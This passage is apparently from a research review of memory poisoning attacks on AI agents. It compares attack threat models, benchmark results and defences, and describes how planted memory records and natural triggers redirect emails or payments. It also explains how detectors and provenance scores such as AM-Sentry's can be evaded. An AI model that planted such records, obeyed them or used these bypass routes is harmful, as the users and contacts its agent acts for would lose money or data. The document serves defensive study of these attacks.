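For a personal assistant, Piet and colleagues are probably right. Anyone can send an email, whereas editing a private memory store requires a break-in, and someone who has broken in may be able to take the data without a backdoor. They also cite earlier demonstrations in which security researchers stole data through the memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. However, the two threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. Trojan Hippo's attacker has less access than AgentPoison's but knows the system prompt, the memory design and the tools. *MemoryGraft* describes its own attacker, who knows which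 files the agent will read, as close to white-box.

Writing directly to the memory is more plausible in the two cases AgentPoison gives, a public wiki and a memory hosted by an outside company. Editing a wiki page is easier than the Trojan Hippo attack in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to get a model to save anything.

*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) separates direct changes to stored files, such as conversation logs, from indirect changes made through earlier prompts. Its example of an indirect change involves ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Researchers poisoned a conversation history that the agent shared between users, and the agent automatically retrieved the poisoned text when dealing with other users. Shared memory is therefore more realistic than Zou and colleagues suggest, at least for agents that serve a group.

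Whether an edit to outside content counts as a direct write to memory also depends on how the developer builds the agent. If the agent reads a wiki page and decides what to remember, an attacker who edits the page still needs the agent to save the planted text. But if the developer loads the whole wiki into the memory store every night, the same edit is a direct write.

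## How do benchmarks and defences treat access at query time?

Most 2026 evaluations of memory poisoning give the attacker no access at query time. The testers write the later request, match its subject to the planted record and count how often the agent misbehaves. This models a natural trigger better than pasting an optimised string into the query, because real users make such requests. But every test request raises the subject, so the results don't show how often users would.

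### Tests that write the later request

MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, has the strictest rules about the later session. The planted record must affect the agent without any further involvement from the attacker. The attacker can put text in web pages, emails, files and tool outputs, but can't read or edit the memory, write as the user or change the system prompt, and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The benchmark also excludes memory shared by several users, which rules out an attack like MINJA.

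Each of MPBench's 3,240 test cases has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task on material that contains the attacker's text, and a judge model then looks for the malicious instruction in the memory store. In the second, the agent gets a new request on a related subject, and the judge checks whether the response follows the instruction. MPBench assumes that the trigger will be delivered, because one language model wrote both the attack and the later request from a single template, which made the request almost certain to suit the stored record.

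The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model much less capable than today's best models. The last column below shows the product of the two rates for each class of attack, averaged across the classes.

| Agent | Record written | Response affected, once written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The benchmark's middle rate is named "retrieval success" but counts affected responses. Hermes has nothing to retrieve, because the stored memory is already in context. The 17% doesn't distinguish between three possible causes of failure on OpenClaw: the model never searched its memory, the record ranked too low, or the model read the record and ignored it.

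One class of attack uses a natural trigger to plant a record. The attacker's text tells the agent to save something if the user agrees to a question, and the agent then asks one that most people would answer with yes. This got a record into OpenClaw's memory 68% of the time, the highest rate for that agent, and into Hermes's 76% of the time. The victim's ordinary words can therefore trigger both the write and the harm, though here too the testers supplied the answer.

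In their MemPoison benchmark (not the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues), Gao and colleagues test dormant records, which take effect only when a particular context arises naturally. An example is a rule that applies only when the agent prepares the monthly financial report. They compare these with single records that are openly harmful, and with attacks split across several records that each look harmless. They ran the benchmark's 1,227 cases on ten models and three memory designs. The table gives the share of poisoned cases in which the agent's response matched the attacker's goal.

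| Defence | Single harmful record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Every case includes a later task designed to retrieve the record, which Gao and colleagues call a trigger query. The 77% rate therefore applies only when the right task comes up. It may exceed the rate for openly harmful records because a dormant record names the task that the tester then requests, but the benchmark doesn't isolate this effect.

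The researchers did, however, measure how context changes a dormant record's effect. They ran each case in both an ordinary context and the trigger context, removed the record, and measured how much less the response matched the attacker's goal. Removal lowered the matching score by 0.41 in the trigger context, which was 0.24 more than in the ordinary one. If both averages cover the same cases, the record still had an effect of about 0.17 without its trigger, so dormant records may be easier to notice than the name suggests.

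### How did the attacker get in?

An attacker who needs nothing at query time must still have a way to plant the record, and some benchmarks leave that step out. *MemSecBench* states that it doesn't model how the attacker gains access to an account or session. It starts after the malicious content has reached the agent.

In 135 of the benchmark's 310 cases, the attacker's content arrives through the user's side of the conversation. To deliver it that way to someone else's private assistant, an attacker would have to take over the account, use an unlocked device or persuade the user to paste something. Only 54 cases use content fetched from outside, such as a web page or an email. The rest use files in the agent's workspace or reusable components such as plugins. The benchmark's overall rate therefore mixes attacks that a stranger could attempt with attacks that may require a login.

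*MemSecBench* tests OpenClaw and Hermes with four memory systems and three language models, for 24 combinations in all. It tracks each attack from storage to a recorded consequence, such as a message that reaches a simulated outside service:

| Step completed | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Record persists in memory | 84% |
| Agent recalls it in the later task | 76% |
| Agent adopts it | 54% |
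| Harmful consequence follows | 50% |

The later task comes from a normal user and contains no attack, but it includes fixed cues that overlap with the record, such as the same names or workflow. Under the threat model, the attacker may know these cues. In a smart home example, the later task also tells the agent to search its memory, so recall there is weak evidence that the agent would have searched without being told to. The later task in another example, about a community event, doesn't include this instruction.

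It is easy to overlook how an attacker would deliver the trigger. For example, the benchmark's comparison with earlier work describes AgentPoison as testing the complete chain of poisoning, retrieval and triggering, although Chen and colleagues added the trigger by hand.

Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, separate five kinds of control over how a memory forms. In the first, which they call Content Poisoning, the attacker decides exactly what goes into the store. They label this a stronger access setting and compare it to AgentPoison's. The other four change the experiences from which the agent forms its memory, by adding fabricated evidence, changing the contexts that true experiences come from, choosing which experiences the agent keeps, or changing the order in which it processes them.

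Attackers with stronger access did not reliably do more damage. In multiple-choice tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Content Poisoning succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing which true experiences to keep. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, Content Poisoning succeeded 91% of the time, close to the 95% for changing the order. Average success rates across all five kinds of attack ranged from 35% on Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

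These rates count only questions that a model answered properly both without memory and with a clean memory, so each model faced a somewhat different set. Pan and colleagues also say they measure susceptibility, not how hard an attack is to carry out. An outsider who emails the agent can choose the order of their own messages, but probably can't choose which experiences the memory system keeps.

The benchmark supplies the later questions, but the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on which question it gets. When the memory came from true experiences with misleading context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved properly on 99% of questions within the original context and 27% of questions outside it. The trigger is a request that looks similar to past ones but differs in a way the memory doesn't record. A user could easily make such a request without anyone's help.

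### The objection to earlier attackers

*When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises both AgentPoison and MINJA for requiring the attacker to have the user's credentials. This criticism of MINJA is fair if each assistant has its own memory, but not if users share a memory, as Dong and colleagues assume, because attackers can then use their own accounts.

In GhostWriter, an alternative attack by email or calendar invitation, the attacker controls only the message, not the user's later requests or how the agent retrieves records. The attacker may be an insider, who knows colleagues' names and current projects, or an outsider, who knows only what is public. In the paper's main example, an email gives a colleague's supposed new address. The agent saves it, and when the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

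The attacker first chooses a request that the victim is likely to make, such as sending an email to a client. A program then groups a public collection of business emails by topic, finds the group nearest to that request and rewrites the malicious message until its vector is close enough to the group's. The attacker's embedder differed from the agents', although both are small open models.

The researchers tested 16 scenarios on five memory agents, each with four language models. The malicious content entered memory about 98% of the time. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents retrieved it about 94% of the time. The evaluation reports that, after retrieval, it changed the agent's behaviour in roughly 60% of cases on average. Each test used a harmless request that suited the planted record, so the results again assume that the user makes the request the attacker expected.

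GhostWriter also assumes, generously, that the agent monitors the inbox by itself and turns every incoming message into a memory, so nobody has to ask it to open the attacker's email. In Trojan Hippo, the user had to ask the assistant to read the inbox first. *When Agents Remember Too Much* therefore removes an unrealistic form of access but adds a condition on the agent's design. Some office agents may well meet that condition, but an assistant that saves only what the user tells it to remember would not.

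### What a grouping by write access leaves out

The survey by Lin and colleagues groups attacks by how the attacker writes to memory, from editing a collection of documents to influencing a web page. This grouping shows which write routes a developer has to secure, but the survey's table doesn't list who brings about each activation condition.

The table lists AgentPoison as an "optimized backdoor", a label that fits an attacker with an account and one who controls a browser extension equally well. It lists eTAMP as "observation-based", which describes how the record entered memory better than what activates it. In eTAMP, the harm occurs during a later task on another site.

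The grouping also doesn't show whose memory the victim's agent searches, which determines whether a "query-only" attacker can reach anyone else. Two more columns would help, one for who supplies the activating words and one for whose account the agent acts under. AgentPoison's entry in the first column would have to be "unspecified".

### Why prompt-injection detectors miss planted records

Prompt injection and memory poisoning both arrive in text that the agent reads, so tools built to catch the first might also stop the second. MPBench tested four such tools against explicit attacks, which contain commands or other telltale phrases, and disguised attacks, which read like ordinary facts, policies or records of past work.

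| Detector | Explicit attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge, is a useful defence against explicit attacks but missed more than half of the disguised ones. For example, a network manual might give a false address at which staff should re-enter their passwords. The sentence contains no order to the agent, and a real manual might have the same sentence with the right address, so a detector can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

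Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of disguised attacks from 18% to 47%, but its detection of explicit ones fell slightly and it flagged more harmless text. Adapting PromptArmor made it worse overall. The researchers conclude that the problem is input screening itself, not the choice of model or training data. Four tools are too few to prove this, but the manual example shows why better training can only partly help.

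The researchers screened the text before it entered memory. Screening the later request would help even less against a natural trigger, because an ordinary question about a client contains nothing suspicious. An artificial trigger isn't a command either, and perplexity filters did little to stop the triggers used in AgentPoison.

### Which access does each defence remove?

Most defences target the memory record or the resulting action and don't try to keep the trigger out of the query. With a natural trigger, the attacker adds nothing to the query that a defence could remove. Each defence below removes something else the attacker needs, but each can be bypassed.

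| Defence | What it takes from the attacker | A route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each user | Planting records for others from one's own account | An email that the victim's agent saves |
| Authenticated writers | Editing the store directly | False statements that the agent itself saves |
| Records that carry their origin | Passing off outside text as the user's own | A hijacked account or a trusted contact's mailbox |
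| Checks on retrieved records | Influence from a record that conflicts with others | A trigger that retrieves only poisoned records |
| Approval before sensitive actions | Turning a record into an action unseen | False advice, which needs no action by the agent |

#### Separate memories

Lin and colleagues express isolation between users as a condition on retrieval:

$$R(q,\pi,M)\subseteq\{m\in M:\pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}$$

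Here $\pi$ is the person asking, $M$ is the memory, and $\mathrm{scope}(m)$ is the set of people allowed to use record $m$. For any query $q$, the agent may retrieve only records whose scope includes $\pi$. This stops MINJA, because the scope of a record made in the attacker's session doesn't include the victim.

It does not stop GhostWriter, because the victim's own agent reads the email and saves the false address in the victim's memory. The victim is therefore in the record's scope, and the condition holds. An attacker who hijacks an account gets past it for the same reason.

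#### Authenticated writers

Lin and colleagues also propose that every record should have an identified source with permission to write it. If an attacker broke into the storage and added AgentPoison's records, those records would fail the check unless the attacker had also stolen the means to authenticate them. Records added to a wiki would also fail if they came from an editor the developer hadn't chosen to trust.

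It is hard to decide who counts as the writer of a record based on an email. If the agent counts as the writer, the record passes the check and the attack works. If the sender does, the developer can refuse records from strangers, but the agent may then fail to store a genuine supplier's new delivery date. In a shared store, a MINJA attacker also passes the check, because the attacker is a real user with permission to ask questions.

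#### Records that carry their origin

A record of where information came from lets the agent treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own words. The second of three storage policies in AM-Sentry, the defence that *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes, shows how this can work. A language model scores each candidate record for future usefulness ($u$), reliability ($r$), type of content ($t$) and origin ($o$), all between 0 and 1. The software then calculates a usefulness score $U$ and a vulnerability score $V$:

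$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o)$$

The software stores the record only if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1 for type, and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore gets $V=1\times0.8=0.8$, and the software rejects it.

Contact details score only 0.1 for type, so a stranger's claim that a colleague has a new address gets $V=0.1\times0.8=0.08$. If the model rates the claim as essential for future work but wholly unreliable, $U=0.6$ and the software stores it. GhostWriter's main example is this kind of claim, and it would pass with the scores that the policy prescribes. The strictest policy should do better because it checks whether a record could change the agent's behaviour or redirect messages, and it uses a second model to check whether the attacker has manipulated the first. AM-Sentry can also screen records at retrieval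 and drop unverifiable claims from untrusted senders. The researchers report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces GhostWriter's success while preserving the agent's usefulness.

Origins can also get lost when the agent rewrites its memories. An email can become a note, then part of a summary that looks like the agent's own conclusion. MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou (2026), addresses this. According to Lin and colleagues, it signs the record of each memory's origin, records which memories came from which others, and connects both records to a gate that controls sensitive actions. The gate can then base its decision on a memory's original source, even if the memory looks harmless.

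That should work however the trigger arrives, since the check concerns the record and the action. A record inserted directly into the store, as in AgentPoison, should also fail because it lacks a valid signature. But the guarantee holds only if the important links between memories stay above an attribution threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the system gives the link between a malicious email and a later summary a score of 0.3. The system would then no longer connect the summary to the email, and the gate may let the payment through. An attacker who knew this might write text that influences a summary without leaving obvious traces in it.

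TMA-NM (Louck, 2026) deals with similar tricks, including a trusted tool that repeats an attacker's claim and several sources that only seem to confirm each other. It ties a record's authority to its authenticated origin or to an explicit endorsement. Lin and colleagues note that this relies on the software labelling origins correctly. TMA-NM would also trust a malicious message sent from a real colleague's hijacked account.

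Ranking records by the reliability of their source is a weaker use of the same information. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this ranking cut the success rate of split attacks from 52% to 17%, presumably because the agent has to retrieve several pieces and missing one can make the attack fail. It had little effect on dormant records. Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi (2026) in which stronger penalties could recover accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence from untrusted sources.

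#### Checks on retrieved records

A-MemGuard, by Wei and colleagues, compares records with each other at retrieval. According to Lin and colleagues, it retrieves several related memories, follows the reasoning each would lead to, treats disagreement as a sign of an attack, and then saves a lesson about the attack for future use. For example, if records of two past invoices led the agent to check the order before paying and a third led it to skip the check, the third would stand out.

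A defence that compares the reasoning in different records needs correct records to compare against. AgentPoison's trigger is designed to retrieve only poisoned records, which would all agree. The same problem arises without such a trigger when the victim asks about a patient or supplier for whom memory holds no correct record. *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds that the method can't work for memories that store facts, since a fact such as a colleague's address contains no reasoning to compare.

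Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard to their benchmark and tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reduced the average attack success rate from 59% to 51%, the largest drop among the five defences they tried. Almost all of the improvement came from attacks that change the order of experiences, whose success rate fell from 57% to 21%. The rate for Content Poisoning, the setting closest to AgentPoison's, stayed at 32%. Because the defence was adapted and the attacks had no optimised triggers, this is weak evidence about the original A-MemGuard, but it gives no reason to expect protection from an attacker who can write to the memory store.

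If the agent can find the malicious record, deleting it is more reliable than judging it at each retrieval. In *MemSecBench*, agents received a neutral request to check their memories for unsafe content. They removed or neutralised the malicious record in 86% of successfully poisoned cases, but in only 56% did they do so without losing any required benign memory. Results for the same memory system, A-Mem, ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent and model. Deletion also doesn't block the route the attacker used, so a second email can plant the record again.

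#### Approval before sensitive actions

Asking a person to approve payments, deletions or outgoing messages can protect against a malicious record regardless of how it got in or who supplied the trigger, unless a compromised front end can also forge the approval. In *MemSecBench*, agents adopted the malicious record in 54% of cases and went on to a harmful consequence in 50%. Very little stopped an agent once it had accepted the record, which suggests that just before the harmful action is a good point to intervene.

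The details shown in a confirmation request matter a great deal. A user who asked the agent to write to a colleague will probably approve a request to "send this email", even if the address is the attacker's. According to Lin and colleagues, PerMIT (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks the user to confirm the exact value and the tool that will use it. The user would then have to approve the address itself, and would catch the fraud only if they knew the correct address or looked it up somewhere other than the agent's memory.
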